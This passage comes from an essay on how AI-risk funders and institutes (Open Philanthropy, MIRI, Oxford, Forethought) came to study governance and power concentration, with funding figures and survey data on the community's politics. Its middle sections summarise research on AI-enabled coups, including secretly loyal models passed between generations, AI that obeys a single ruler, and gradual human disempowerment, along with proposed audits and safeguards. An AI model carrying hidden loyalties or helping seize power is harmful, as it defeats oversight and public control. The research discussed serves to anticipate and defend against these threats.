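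Open Philanthropy agreed with Richard Danzig, the former Navy Secretary whom Dafoe thanked in his agenda, that security officials often mistake technological superiority for safety. It feared that pursuing superiority would cause accidents, arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, like the one in the earlier missile submarine example. A first strike can happen even when every machine obeys its owner, so part of this concern about races doesn't depend on the fear that machines will disobey. But the grant was about states, and Open Philanthropy did not list a company's power over the public among its reasons. It also worried again that regulation would come too early.

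The grant was meant partly to reduce the danger of an arms race, but nobody could be sure that CSET would make one less likely. If CSET influenced the Biden administration's policy on China, as Transformer suggested, the grant may have helped to intensify a race.

### How much money went to governance

A genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 puts spending on governance at $0.4 million for 2018, $1.5 million for 2020, $3.6 million for 2021, $10.3 million for 2022 and $18.4 million for 2023, a 46-fold increase from 2018 to 2023. But the Georgetown grant alone was three times the 2023 figure.

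The genealogy lists 323 events. Its compilers collected most of them by hand from announcements, tax filings and similar records, and used scripts for some annual totals. Each row records one fact with its source and a level of confidence. The compilers kept individual grants separate from donors' annual totals to avoid counting the same money twice, and they searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones. They recorded the $55 million for Georgetown as a 2019 event, but their annual series has no governance figure for that year. Their 2021 figure is also too small to include two further grants to the Georgetown centre.

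| Year | Governance spending in the series | Open Philanthropy grants not included |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | No figure | $1.5 million to UCLA, $0.3 million to Yale, and part of the $30 million for OpenAI |
| 2019 | No figure | $55 million to Georgetown |
| 2021 | $3.6 million | $46.9 million to Georgetown |

The UCLA grant paid for two fellows to study AI policy for three years (Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*). The Yale money was for Dafoe's research and two assistants (Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*). The genealogy counts the OpenAI grant as technical safety, but Muehlhauser guessed that between 35% and 90% of it, or $10.5 million to $27 million, supported governance.

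Starting in 2018 also makes the later growth look larger. The figure for that year is almost the same as a single grant, the $429,770 Open Philanthropy gave to Oxford for Dafoe's work. Muehlhauser lists two other grants from 2018 that went almost entirely to governance. He counts one such grant in 2016, three in 2017, three in 2018, one in 2019 and 14 in 2020. He warned that spending "fluctuates greatly" because it depends on staff time and which opportunities turn up.

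Divided evenly over its five years, the first Georgetown grant comes to $11 million a year from 2019. Large-scale spending on governance began well before ChatGPT made AI a major public issue in late 2022, so Open Philanthropy's insiders cannot have been reacting to the public alarm that followed.

### Whether the funders led

The 2015 grants show how hard it is to separate the influence of funders from that of researchers. Bostrom applied for money to start a policy centre, but GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* records that the institute had invited proposals for new centres on policy and forecasting. He therefore deserves a little less credit for the idea than his application alone would suggest. However, Tallinn was one of the institute's co-founders, so the invitation also came from an insider.

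Karnofsky in turn learned from people already in the field. Inside Philanthropy's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported in 2016 that the Future of Life Institute had partly won him over. Open Philanthropy also funded Dafoe after his work was under way. His group had started in 2016, and the grant to Yale arrived in July 2017, the month he finished the first draft of his agenda. The Future of Life Institute gave him another $276,000 for a project whose abstract noted that the need for new institutions had "so far inspired very little academic work".

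At Georgetown, the funder seems to have taken the lead: Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* describes Open Philanthropy's grant as having "incubated" the centre, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that Open Philanthropy usually finds grants through its own research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people doing non-technical work on AI safety rose from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025. The growth followed the largest early grants, but ChatGPT would have attracted both staff and money in those years, so the timing is weak evidence that the grants caused it. Researchers seem to have chosen the subject first, and funders seem to have then decided how large the field would become and whether it would be based in a philosophy department or in Washington.

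A change of donors could support the political explanation. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that 2015 was apparently the last year the libertarian Peter Thiel donated in this area. Moskovitz, who has given heavily to Democrats, became much more important from 2016. The field's average politics may have changed because a donor left. The arithmetic of updating and entry would miss this unless we added a term for departures.

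The timing fits, but two other facts do not. Yudkowsky's institute did not take up governance when Thiel stopped supporting it. And the earliest grant that Muehlhauser classed as almost entirely governance went to someone from the founders' old circle, Robin Hanson, an economist who had written for the Extropians' magazine in the 1990s. Open Philanthropy, a donor with different politics from Thiel's, gave him $277,435 in 2016 to study a future in which control of AI is spread among many actors instead of belonging to one group, firm or state.

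### MIRI's years of mathematics

MIRI narrowed its work shortly before the rest of the field broadened. It sold the Singularity Summit, its annual public conference, after the 2012 event, and in 2013 it reduced its outreach to concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI" (Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). This research, later called agent foundations, concerned how an ideal reasoner should behave, including how confident it should be in a mathematical statement it has not yet proved and how it should choose when others can predict its choice. Shulman had written about arms control at MIRI, but the new programme left little room for such work.

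Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as director in June 2015, described MIRI's subject as "technical problems of long-term AI safety" (Soares). The *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* explains why these problems seemed urgent. People will give a powerful system goals that only approximate what they want, so it will probably have incentives that conflict catastrophically with their real aims. If the system becomes much more intelligent than people, it is likely to win the conflict. Nobody knows whether such systems are 15 years away or 150, so there may be little time to change research directions once they are near.

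According to this argument, a reliable alignment method would be valuable no matter who owned the machine. A small institute with mathematicians on its staff had good reason to look for one, and in 2004 Yudkowsky had already ranked the technical problem above the choice of goals. The argument's weak point was its assumption that the mathematics would help with the systems companies actually built, which Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted.

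### From mathematics to a halt

In March 2023 Yudkowsky publicly called for a worldwide halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. MIRI began to shift its work towards policy and public communication in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that people are on course to build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to give them goals compatible with human survival. MIRI still believed that alignment was necessary but no longer expected researchers to achieve it in time.

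Barnett and Scher's agenda contains about 400 research questions. It covers four kinds of catastrophe: loss of control to AI systems, misuse, war between great powers, and lock-in, in which the world gets stuck in a harmful condition such as a permanent authoritarian regime. War and lock-in can happen even if AI systems obey people. Barnett and Scher then rate four possible futures on each of these risks.

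| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to stop AI development, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

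Barnett and Scher prefer a halt. Someone who cared only about lock-in would have no reason to agree, because three of the four futures have the same lock-in rating. But a halt is the only future rated as having a low risk of losing control, and the only one rated as having a low risk of war. Barnett and Scher call loss of control the "default" result of building superintelligence soon, and say they want the means to halt AI because a halt is the best way to reduce that risk. MIRI had therefore changed its remedy and added to its list of dangers, but it still ranked misalignment first.

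The "medium" rating for lock-in matters because the proposed halt would need strong institutions. Governments would have to monitor advanced chips around the world, perhaps for decades, and enforce the ban. Whoever ran this system could abuse it, as Bostrom had recognised in his note on the singleton. MIRI accepts that danger because it thinks the alternative is likely to kill everyone. Although its co-founder used to be a libertarian, MIRI now asks states to control an entire industry.

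### One circle, two histories

The two groups disagreed more about how likely misalignment was than about whether powerful people were dangerous. In 2016 Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely, and he also considered misuse, arms races and bad policy. MIRI thought such an accident was the likely result of successfully building advanced AI, so it treated other subjects as secondary while it believed that mathematics might prevent one. Muehlhauser had led MIRI before working for Open Philanthropy, and people at both organisations knew the founders' writings.

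Open Philanthropy and MIRI both count against the prediction that insiders will not change, but Open Philanthropy is the stronger evidence because it clearly widened what it funded. A defender of the prediction can fairly say that MIRI kept its ranking of risks for more than twenty years and changed only when its first plan looked hopeless. MIRI also fits the prediction that change will be smallest near a founder, since it was the institute where Yudkowsky had the most influence and the last to take up governance.

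That result does not establish a political cause, as Bostrom's institute shows. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both taken part in Extropian circles, and each led or guided an institute with a strong interest in superintelligence. Yet Bostrom sought money for policy research in 2015, eight years before MIRI turned to governance. A founder can have a lasting effect on an institute, but the politics these two once shared cannot explain why their institutes took up governance at such different times.

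## A second test: the return of power concentration as a research subject in 2025

Dafoe's 2018 agenda put totalitarianism first in its list of catastrophes. Seven years later, people in the same field were presenting AI-assisted tyranny as a danger that hardly anyone studied. In the career guide *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) knew of only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, working to prevent it. The revival of the subject in 2025 is a second test of who changes a field, and it shows how much of the change of 2016–2018 had lasted.

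### What counted as neglect

Research on power concentration continued after 2018. In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann wrote about reducing the danger from malevolent leaders. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could preserve a regime's goals for an extremely long time. The report examined how permanent totalitarianism might come about, a subject to which Shulman had given a sentence or two in 2011.

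But these works were scattered. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects on the subject through *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, and its first aim was "to understand who is working on this problem". The institute had helped to pay for Dafoe's research in 2017, and it would hardly have needed to ask this if the subject had flourished since then. In September 2025 Hadshar knew of no other public round of grants for such work. If "a few dozen" people working on the subject means 40, they made up at most 8% of the roughly 500 people doing non-technical work on AI safety that year.

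Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people who worried about AI catastrophes had mostly discussed deliberate misuse, such as new bioweapons, and misaligned systems that suddenly act against people. Governance researchers therefore worked on tests for dangerous abilities in models. These tests can show that a model would help a terrorist, but not who could overrule the model's owner.

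Hadshar's claim of neglect is also narrower than it sounds. It leaves out the many officials, lawyers, academics and campaigners who try to limit ordinary concentrations of power, and AI Now had never stopped criticising the largest companies. 80,000 Hours, which published the guide, ranks problems partly by how few people work on them, which gives it some reason to define this one narrowly. The Future of Life Institute's uncertainty about whom to fund is better evidence that the subject had faded within the field.

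### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson used a theory by the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain the report. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so in a crisis they try to join whichever side they expect to win. A plotter with a tenth of the army can therefore succeed by seizing the radio station and announcing victory, even if most soldiers object, because none of them knows how many others do. Hadshar's guide gives some extreme examples. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

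New rulers still depend on other people after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular it had to return power to a more democratic one. AI could free rulers from this dependence, and the report describes three ways it would also help them take power.

One way to concentrate power is to replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey a single person. This idea extends Dafoe's warning about autonomous weapons. Davidson thinks it might be legal in the United States to program military robots to follow only the president's orders.

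Loyalties could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell the company's systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. If the army later bought these models, it would have weapons loyal to somebody outside the government. Davidson suggests that 10% of the army's AI systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

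Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could use these to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons, without human staff who might report them.

These concerns are independent, and they give companies a role they lacked in the older texts. One of Davidson's tyrants is a chief executive rather than a political leader like Dafoe's.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also want audits for hidden loyalties, better protection against unauthorised changes to a model, and more openness about what the newest systems can do. They think legislatures and courts should have access to capable AI, and that many people should share control of military systems. In the interview, Davidson added that companies could deposit a copy of each model in a secure place. Investigators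 could examine it years later with better tools, which would make planting a secret loyalty much riskier.

The rules would be hard to write. Laws are often unclear, and Davidson suggested that an AI system might act on its prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule. But if the judges had joined the plot, this would lead the system to help them, so it would have to predict how reasonable judges would rule instead. Hadshar's guide raises the more general difficulty that giving officials more control over AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for the officials to do so.

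### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They begin by observing that economies and states serve people tolerably well, and give two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the police. They think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

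Suppose, for example, that an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60, about their share in the United States, and the state taxes all income at 30%. The government could save 2 units by neglecting schools and hospitals, but workers would then produce and earn a fifth less. The state would lose 30% of 12 units, or 3.6 units, in taxes and end up 1.6 units worse off. If machines did most of the work and workers earned only 10 units, the same neglect would reduce tax revenue by 30% of 2 units, or 0.6 units, and leave the state 1.4 units better off.

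Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens' protections weaken together, so voters may be less able to secure good schools once the government no longer needs their labour. That government may also have automated police that never refuse an order, and companies that have grown rich on AI can pay to influence elections. Remedies can also create another form of dependence. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people come to rely on it as it stops needing them.

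The best evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. They need less tax from their citizens and tend to give them less say in government. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive the loss of this incentive. AI would be a harder test for them, because Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals and serve in its army, and AI could reduce that need too.

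Kulveit and colleagues' argument is only partly about power concentration. They say that earlier writers focused on AI giving power to a small group of people, and they add the possibility that power passes to AI systems while every human loses influence. This could happen even if each system followed its instructions exactly, so aligning systems one at a time would not prevent it. The argument is close to Dafoe's fear that competition erodes values, and they cite his earlier work on competition. They also trace the idea to Bostrom, a founder of the field, whose 2002 paper gave the field its first list of existential risks. The list includes a slow decline in which evolutionary development erodes "our potential or even our core values".

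The argument has since attracted detailed criticism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the accounts of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is reasonable to question, because if mass unemployment caused a revolt or a financial crisis, investment in AI might stop while the economy still needed human workers, leaving them some leverage.

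### Power without a coup

Hadshar's guide combines the two lines of research. It describes power grabs, economic forces and damage to people's ability to understand events, and treats the combination as more dangerous than any one of them. In its fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a council that controls American AI development, and also supplies the council's advisers, security and data analysis. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese lead. Citizens consult their AI assistants, which Apex or its merger partner built, and the assistants tell them the merger serves the national interest. By 2035 the executives no longer need to seize control, although they could.

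In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar explained why ordinary people might be unable to resist. At present everybody can withhold their labour, and nobody can confiscate it. A billionaire who wants thousands of people to do something must find, persuade and organise them. With AI, the billionaire could pay for more copies of the AI instead, so wealth would turn into power much faster.

Hadshar also said that if AI stopped improving today, extreme power concentration would not be much of a worry. Companies would still have too much influence, but within the historical range. This is the clearest difference from AI Now, which objects to the power that companies already have. Hadshar's threshold for extreme concentration is a handful of people making all the important decisions, perhaps forever, which is much closer to Bostrom's idea of an existential risk.

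The 80,000 Hours careers site now lists extreme power concentration among its core problems and gradual disempowerment among its emerging priorities. This will probably attract new researchers, though Hadshar advises most readers only to keep the danger in mind for now. Badly planned work could give ambitious people ideas about how to take power, or start a scramble to take it before someone else does.

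### Left and right

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued shortly before the 2024 American election that AI safety had become too influential to keep neglecting politics. In a talk to effective altruists in Boston, he divided people who worry about AI into two camps. One fears anarchy, such as terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon, and wants central control. The other fears concentrated power and wants to spread AI widely. Ngo linked the first camp with Democrats and East Coast elites, and the second with Republicans, Silicon Valley and Elon Musk. He sympathized with the right. He wanted rules for AI with checks and balances as strong as those in the US Constitution, so that both camps could trust them.

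When Ngo published the talk, several readers disputed his map. Besides the reader who pointed to the left's campaigns against large technology companies, another reported finding distrust of AI companies in almost every left-leaning forum they read. Ngo accepted the point about corporate power but not about state power. Two readers also disagreed about what spreads power. One said image generators had decentralised it, because anyone could now make pictures in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. The other replied that Studio Ghibli had lost control of its style and OpenAI had benefited.

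The readers made the stronger case about who worries. Both sides fear unaccountable power, but the left thinks first of companies and the right of governments, and they favour different remedies. Ngo's own history does not fully fit his account either. In the same discussion he said that the crisis on OpenAI's board and, to a lesser extent, Musk's purchase of Twitter had made him think about politics. He found it crazy that anyone could get so much power for $44 billion. Ngo is on the right and was still alarmed by what one rich person could buy, so a founder's politics would not necessarily have kept him from noticing private power.

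### Whether the machine would obey

Some people who expect misalignment think a would-be ruler would lose control to the AI before he could take power. One of them makes this argument in a dialogue about a billionaire who tells a superintelligence to terraform Mars. If it follows his words exactly, it may use up the Earth for materials. He could ask it to do what he means instead, but he has never considered most of the choices it will face, and some of his wishes contradict others. It could also talk him into wanting whatever is easiest to provide. To serve him well, it would have to act on his idealised wishes, as Yudkowsky proposed for humanity in 2004, and nobody knows how to make a machine do that. On this view, an ambitious chief executive would probably die along with everyone else.

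The argument is strong against a plan to rule the world forever through a superintelligence, but much weaker against a coup, which needs only systems that obey for a few weeks. One reader pointed out in a comment on the dialogue that surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated policing require less capable AI than human extinction does. The dialogue itself accepts that present systems already help governments watch and control people.

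Hadshar mentions a gentler version, in which fear of misalignment protects us because ambitious people will not trust an AI system that might turn on them. This works only if they are afraid, and people who seize power tend to be confident, like the optimistic states that Shulman and Armstrong expected to lead a race.

A harder objection came up when Davidson presented the coup report online. It assumes that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and that a human ruler would prevent an AI takeover by ending the race. If the harm of an AI takeover is set at 100 and its chance is otherwise 30%, the expected harm is 30, compared with 10 from a human takeover. On these assumptions, preventing coups does harm whenever the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%.

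Someone replying in the same discussion identified the weak point in this argument. A coup succeeds only if the AI systems hand power to the plotter, so successful coups would happen mostly in worlds where alignment was going well. If the chance of an AI takeover in those worlds is only 2%, a coup causes a loss of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 2. The remaining disagreement is about how often AI systems would obey, and a person's view of markets or the state does little to settle that.

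### Who brought the subject back

The 2016 dividing line between insiders and newcomers is too early for this case, and 2024 is a better one. Nearly all the leading authors were already in the field by then. Dafoe thanked Hadshar in his 2018 agenda. Davidson had studied how quickly AI might improve, and Finnveden had written about lock-in with Shulman. Kulveit had worked at Bostrom's institute, and his co-author David Krueger had published a research agenda on AI and existential risk with Andrew Critch in 2020. Cullen O'Keefe, who had led the work on the windfall clause, was the lead author of the main paper on training AI systems to obey the law, one of the safeguards Hadshar recommends. The subject's return therefore reflects much more updating than entry, as the earlier calculation used those terms.

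The researchers' training does not explain the revival well either. Davidson took his account of coups from a political scientist, and Kulveit and colleagues took their account of oil states from other scholars. But the people who applied these ideas to AI were mostly known for work on other questions, and they read the political science once they needed it.

The researchers at Forethought, which published *AI-Enabled Coups*, were not escaping from Bostrom's influence, although the timing could suggest it. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024, and the main works appeared within about a year. But Forethought wants to be seen as the institute's successor, and its senior researchers are Davidson and William MacAskill, the co-founder of effective altruism. Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups were the first subject on which Forethought, or at least Davidson, had really focused.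 Dafoe had also written his agenda at Bostrom's institute.

Political events contributed to the revival but came too late to start it. Davidson cites Hungary and Venezuela as democracies whose leaders removed the limits on their own power, and says many commentators see the same happening in the United States. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 must have made readers more receptive. But the Future of Life Institute had called for proposals in 2024, and Kulveit and colleagues published their paper the month he took office, so they had written most of it before he returned.

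Changes in AI itself fit the dates better. In 2018 a secretly loyal AI system was science fiction. By 2025 researchers had trained models with hidden goals in experiments, companies were trying to automate their own research, and only a few of them could afford to build the most capable systems. A researcher could then describe step by step how an AI company might carry out a coup, which Dafoe could not have done in 2018.

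This does not explain the gap before 2024. The staff and institutions of 2016–2018 lasted, and so did their interest in competition between states, but their concern with tyranny produced little research for several years. Part of the reason may be that governments and AI companies have much less use for research on how to restrain them than for tests that show whether a model can help make a bioweapon.

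## What the cases share, and which causes fit them best

The political-composition explanation works only if the field leaned libertarian before 2016 and less so afterwards. Nobody seems to have polled the few dozen people who worked on AI risk in those years. The nearest substitutes are surveys of effective altruists and of readers of LessWrong, the website that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. The field recruited from both groups.

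### Politics among readers and effective altruists

A 2014 survey of 1,503 LessWrong readers offered five political labels. About 39% chose social democratic, 28% liberal and 25% libertarian. ingres (2016), who ran the next survey, also invited people who had left for related blogs and forums, and got 3,083 responses. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four* (2016) lists political labels for 1,515 of them in a table on charitable giving. Of these, 580 were progressives, social democrats or socialists, 190 were libertarians, and 245 were left-libertarians, who usually distrust the state and are concerned about inequality. Few of the libertarians had joined the Libertarian Party. Of the 923 Americans who answered a question about party registration, 358 were Democrats, 72 Republicans and 26 Libertarians, and about half belonged to no party.

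Effective altruists leaned further left. In *EA Survey 2017 Series*, 65% of respondents were on the left and 9% were libertarians. In *EA Survey 2018 Series*, Whetstone (2018) put the left at 61% but warned that the question ignored differences between countries. The table also includes later surveys, among them *2022 Survey Results* for LessWrong and *EA Survey 2022* for effective altruists. For LessWrong, "left of centre" combines liberals, progressives, social democrats and socialists.

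| Survey | Respondents | Libertarian | Left of centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2014 | 1,503 | 25% | 67% |
| LessWrong 2016 | 3,083 (labels for 1,515) | 13%, or 29% with left-libertarians | 38% |
| LessWrong 2022 | 186 | 34% | 50% |
| LessWrong 2023 | 558 | 25% | 61% |
| LessWrong 2024 | 279 | 28% | 57% |
| Effective altruists 2017 | Not given | 9% | 65% |
| Effective altruists 2018 | 2,607 | Not given | 61% |
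| Effective altruists 2022 | 3,567 | Not given | 77% |
| Effective altruists 2024 | 2,078 | 7% | 70% |

The libertarian share was about the same in 2023 as in 2014, although the field had taken up governance in between. The 2016 figures look different mainly because that survey offered many more labels. The high share in 2022 comes from a very small sample, and Skyler, who organised the 2022 and 2023 surveys, suspected that a write-in option had drawn votes away from the other labels.

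A quarter is still high compared with the 15% of 203 specialists in social and political philosophy who accepted or leaned towards libertarianism in an earlier poll of academic philosophers. So libertarians were unusually common around the founders, as claimed. But they were a minority even among LessWrong readers, most of whom would have had no political reason to ignore the owners of AI.

Many of these readers were quick to see a danger in powerful owners once somebody raised the subject. The 2016 survey asked people to pick two worries about a future in which machines end almost all employment. The most popular, with 1,066 votes, was that the rich would take all the resources and leave everyone else poor or starving. The worry that the machines would not need us and would let us starve or kill us got 416 votes. However, the question was about jobs, which naturally brings wealth to mind.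 When the same survey asked which disaster was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity by 2100, 17% chose unfriendly AI and 9% chose economic or political collapse.

The 2014 survey allows a more direct test. Respondents rated their agreement with MIRI's mission, and the organisers published a list of correlations between answers to different questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If libertarian politics made people worry about misaligned AI, supporters of MIRI's mission should have wanted lower taxes and a lower minimum wage. Neither view is listed as correlating with support for the mission, though the list includes values as low as 0.1. Support for a basic income is listed at 0.107, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in support for MIRI.

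Support for MIRI correlated much more strongly with belief that someone now alive will reach the age of 1,000 (0.293) and with belief that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work (0.223). This suggests that the transhumanist half of the political explanation is better supported than the libertarian half. However, support for MIRI also correlated with belief in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (0.263), which has nothing to do with living longer. Yudkowsky had argued for all of these ideas in his essays, so the survey may only show that people who agreed with him about one thing tended to agree with him about others.

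### From readers to researchers

These surveys of readers are weak evidence about researchers. Thousands of people answered them and only a few dozen worked in the field, so the researchers could have been very different from the other readers. If 25% of readers were libertarian, and they were four times as likely as other readers to take up the work, 57% of the researchers would have been libertarian.

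AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists in 2024. About 55% of the researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with 80% of the effective altruists. The researchers also tended to put more weight on liberty as a moral value. Using the effective altruists to estimate the researchers' politics would therefore have overstated the share of progressives by about 25 percentage points, an error that makes the political explanation look worse.

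Even this survey is of limited use for 2016. Most of the researchers were under 30, only about 40% had spent two years or more in the field, and AE Studio found them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They were also technical researchers, while the newcomers who matter most here worked on governance.

A survey of the founders' readers cannot establish the founders' own politics. The safest evidence is what people have said about themselves or whether they have stood for office, and by that standard the politics of most people in these cases are unknown. The exceptions include Flynn, who ran for Congress as a Democrat in 2022, and Yudkowsky, a doubtful former libertarian.

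Bostrom is harder to classify, but in 2004 he and the bioethicist James Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in the United States. Hughes argued for "democratic transhumanism", in which the state would make new technologies safe and available to everyone. The institute describes itself as technoprogressive and has tried to influence public policy to spread the benefits of technology and reduce its risks. In 2006 it began a programme to find and promote global solutions to threats to civilisation.

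One of the field's two main founders was willing to found an organisation and work on public policy with Hughes, a left-leaning transhumanist, eleven years before winning a grant for AI policy. This shows that transhumanism did not commit people to free markets, though it doesn't show that the two men shared all their politics, and Hughes was the one who ran the organisation. Anyone who argues that the founders' politics determined what the field studied has to specify which founder's politics they mean, and at what time.

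### The cases side by side

The next table compares the cases on these points and then on the five predictions. "Fits" means the case turned out as the political explanation predicted, and "no test" means the case could not have supported or contradicted that explanation. The Cambridge column covers both centres, and the Open Philanthropy column includes the centre it paid for at Georgetown.

| | Oxford | Cambridge | OpenAI | AI Now | Open Philanthropy | MIRI |
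|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier ties to the field** | Bostrom yes, Dafoe no | Tallinn and Ó hÉigeartaigh yes, Cave no | Musk and Altman, only just | None | Karnofsky and Muehlhauser | Yudkowsky |
| **Training** | Philosophy, political science | Philosophy, astronomy, programming | Engineering, investment | Media studies, rhetoric | Charity evaluation | Self-taught AI theory, mathematics |
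| **Documented politics** | Flynn a Democrat, others unknown | Rees a non-party peer, others unknown | Praised liberty and backed regulation in 2015 | For regulation and unions | Wary of early regulation, otherwise unknown | Yudkowsky a doubtful ex-libertarian, others unknown |
| **Concern about power or races** | Mostly independent | Both kinds | Both kinds | Independent, about power only | Both kinds | Both kinds, ranked below misalignment |
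| **Trigger** | 2015 grant, AlphaGo | Growing talk of a race | Google's lead | Algorithms already in use | Belief that AI might come soon | Doubt that alignment would come in time |
| **Main money** | Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy | Leverhulme Trust, Tallinn and others | Musk and other donors | MacArthur Foundation and others | Moskovitz and Tuna | Private donors, Open Philanthropy |
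| **1. Founders overlook power and races** | Mixed | No test | Fails | No test | Fails | Mixed |
| **2. Newcomers with other politics bring the change** | Mixed | Mixed | Fails | Fits, in a separate field | Fails | Unknown |
| **3. Insiders do not change** | Fails | Fails | No test | No test | Fails | Mixed |
| **4. Founders with other politics rank risks differently** | No test | Mixed | No test | Fits | No test | No test |
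| **5. Less change near the founders** | Fails | Fails, weakly | No test | Fits, weakly | Fits, weakly | Fits |

Adding up the verdicts would be a mistake, because the columns are not independent. Bostrom's 2015 grant, for example, belongs to both Oxford and Cambridge, and the same funder appears in three columns. Some verdicts are also debatable, such as the one for MIRI on the third prediction.

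The explanation fits AI Now best, but AI Now's founders never joined the field it is meant to explain. Within that field, no case clearly supports the prediction that insiders would not change. In every case except AI Now, someone who had already written about AI risk or funded research on it proposed or hosted the new work. None of these people is known to have reported a change in political outlook at the time.

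MIRI is the most useful case for judging the other possible causes. It took up governance eight years after Bostrom's institute did, and a cause that reached both equally cannot explain that gap.

### Dafoe's two-year lag

In May 2018, Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that governance research follows directly from concern about very powerful AI, so it grew for the same reasons as technical safety research, about two years later. He thought the delay probably arose because AI researchers were close enough to the technology to see the problem right away, while social scientists and policymakers were further from it.

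The two-year figure came from comparing two conferences. At a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015, AI safety was still something like a secret interest. Dafoe repeated a story about a doctoral student and a supervisor who met there, neither having known that the other cared about the subject. By the next meeting, in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, safety researchers had published agendas and leading laboratories were working on the problem. Several people at Asilomar said governance seemed to be where safety had been two years earlier. Dafoe expected a much more substantial community within two years, and Georgetown received its $55 million in January 2019.

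The lag varied widely between groups. Bostrom's institute hired its first technical AI researchers in 2011 and 2012 and won its policy grant in 2015, three or four years later. MIRI moved to policy ten years after deciding to concentrate on mathematics. Open Philanthropy had almost no lag, since it made its first governance grant in 2016, the same year it made AI a priority. Garfinkel, who joined Dafoe at about that time, recalls in *Fireside Chat* that almost nobody was working on either safety or long-term governance. Two years fairly describes the lag for the field as a whole, but no single cause seems to have determined it.

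Dafoe's reason for the delay is less convincing. If closeness to the technology were what mattered, computer scientists should have been the first to worry. But Bostrom, a philosopher, and Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, had both written about controlling superintelligence by 2005. The worry then spread to computer scientists, and only afterwards to political scientists.

A better reason may be that the technical problems were easier to hand to other people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave engineers five of them in 2016, but governance had no comparable list until Dafoe's agenda appeared two years later. Flynn called the early governance work "disentangling research", which meant sorting out what the questions were. Dafoe thought this was the highest priority but hard to do with many people. A student in 2016 could therefore start on reward hacking right away, but would have had to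 invent a topic in governance.

On the lag account, the founders had a kind of influence that did not depend on their politics. They had spent years making one set of problems precise, so newcomers began with those. The account also implies that insiders would change as readily as newcomers and that the newcomers' politics would matter little, which is roughly what happened at Oxford and Open Philanthropy.

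### AlphaGo and the belief that AI might come soon

AlphaGo explains the timing of one important decision, Dafoe's decision to write to Bostrom in 2016. It cannot explain Bostrom's policy grant of July 2015 or the founding of OpenAI that December, because DeepMind did not announce AlphaGo until January 2016.

Progress in Go showed that machines were improving quickly, which was as good a reason to study misalignment as to study politics. But Dafoe drew a political lesson from it. He said the progress had surprised people because a company had put far more talent and money into the problem than outsiders realised, and not necessarily because of a technical breakthrough. On that view, people had misjudged the company as much as the technology, and needed to pay more attention to what companies were doing.

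AlphaGo was one of several events that made people expect powerful AI sooner. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, *Superintelligence* came out the same year, and Dafoe helped survey researchers who had published at the two leading AI conferences. On average, they gave about a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 10 years, and 30% within 25. Dafoe did not regard the researchers as authorities on forecasting, but he thought these chances were high enough to justify starting work.

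This broader change of belief fits the cases better than AlphaGo does alone. It influenced both Karnofsky and Dafoe. It also helps explain the case of MIRI, whose staff already thought that powerful AI might be near and so had much less to learn from AlphaGo. But the explanation relies mostly on what people said afterwards about their own reasons, and it explains their urgency better than it explains their choice of subject.

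### New disciplines and new money

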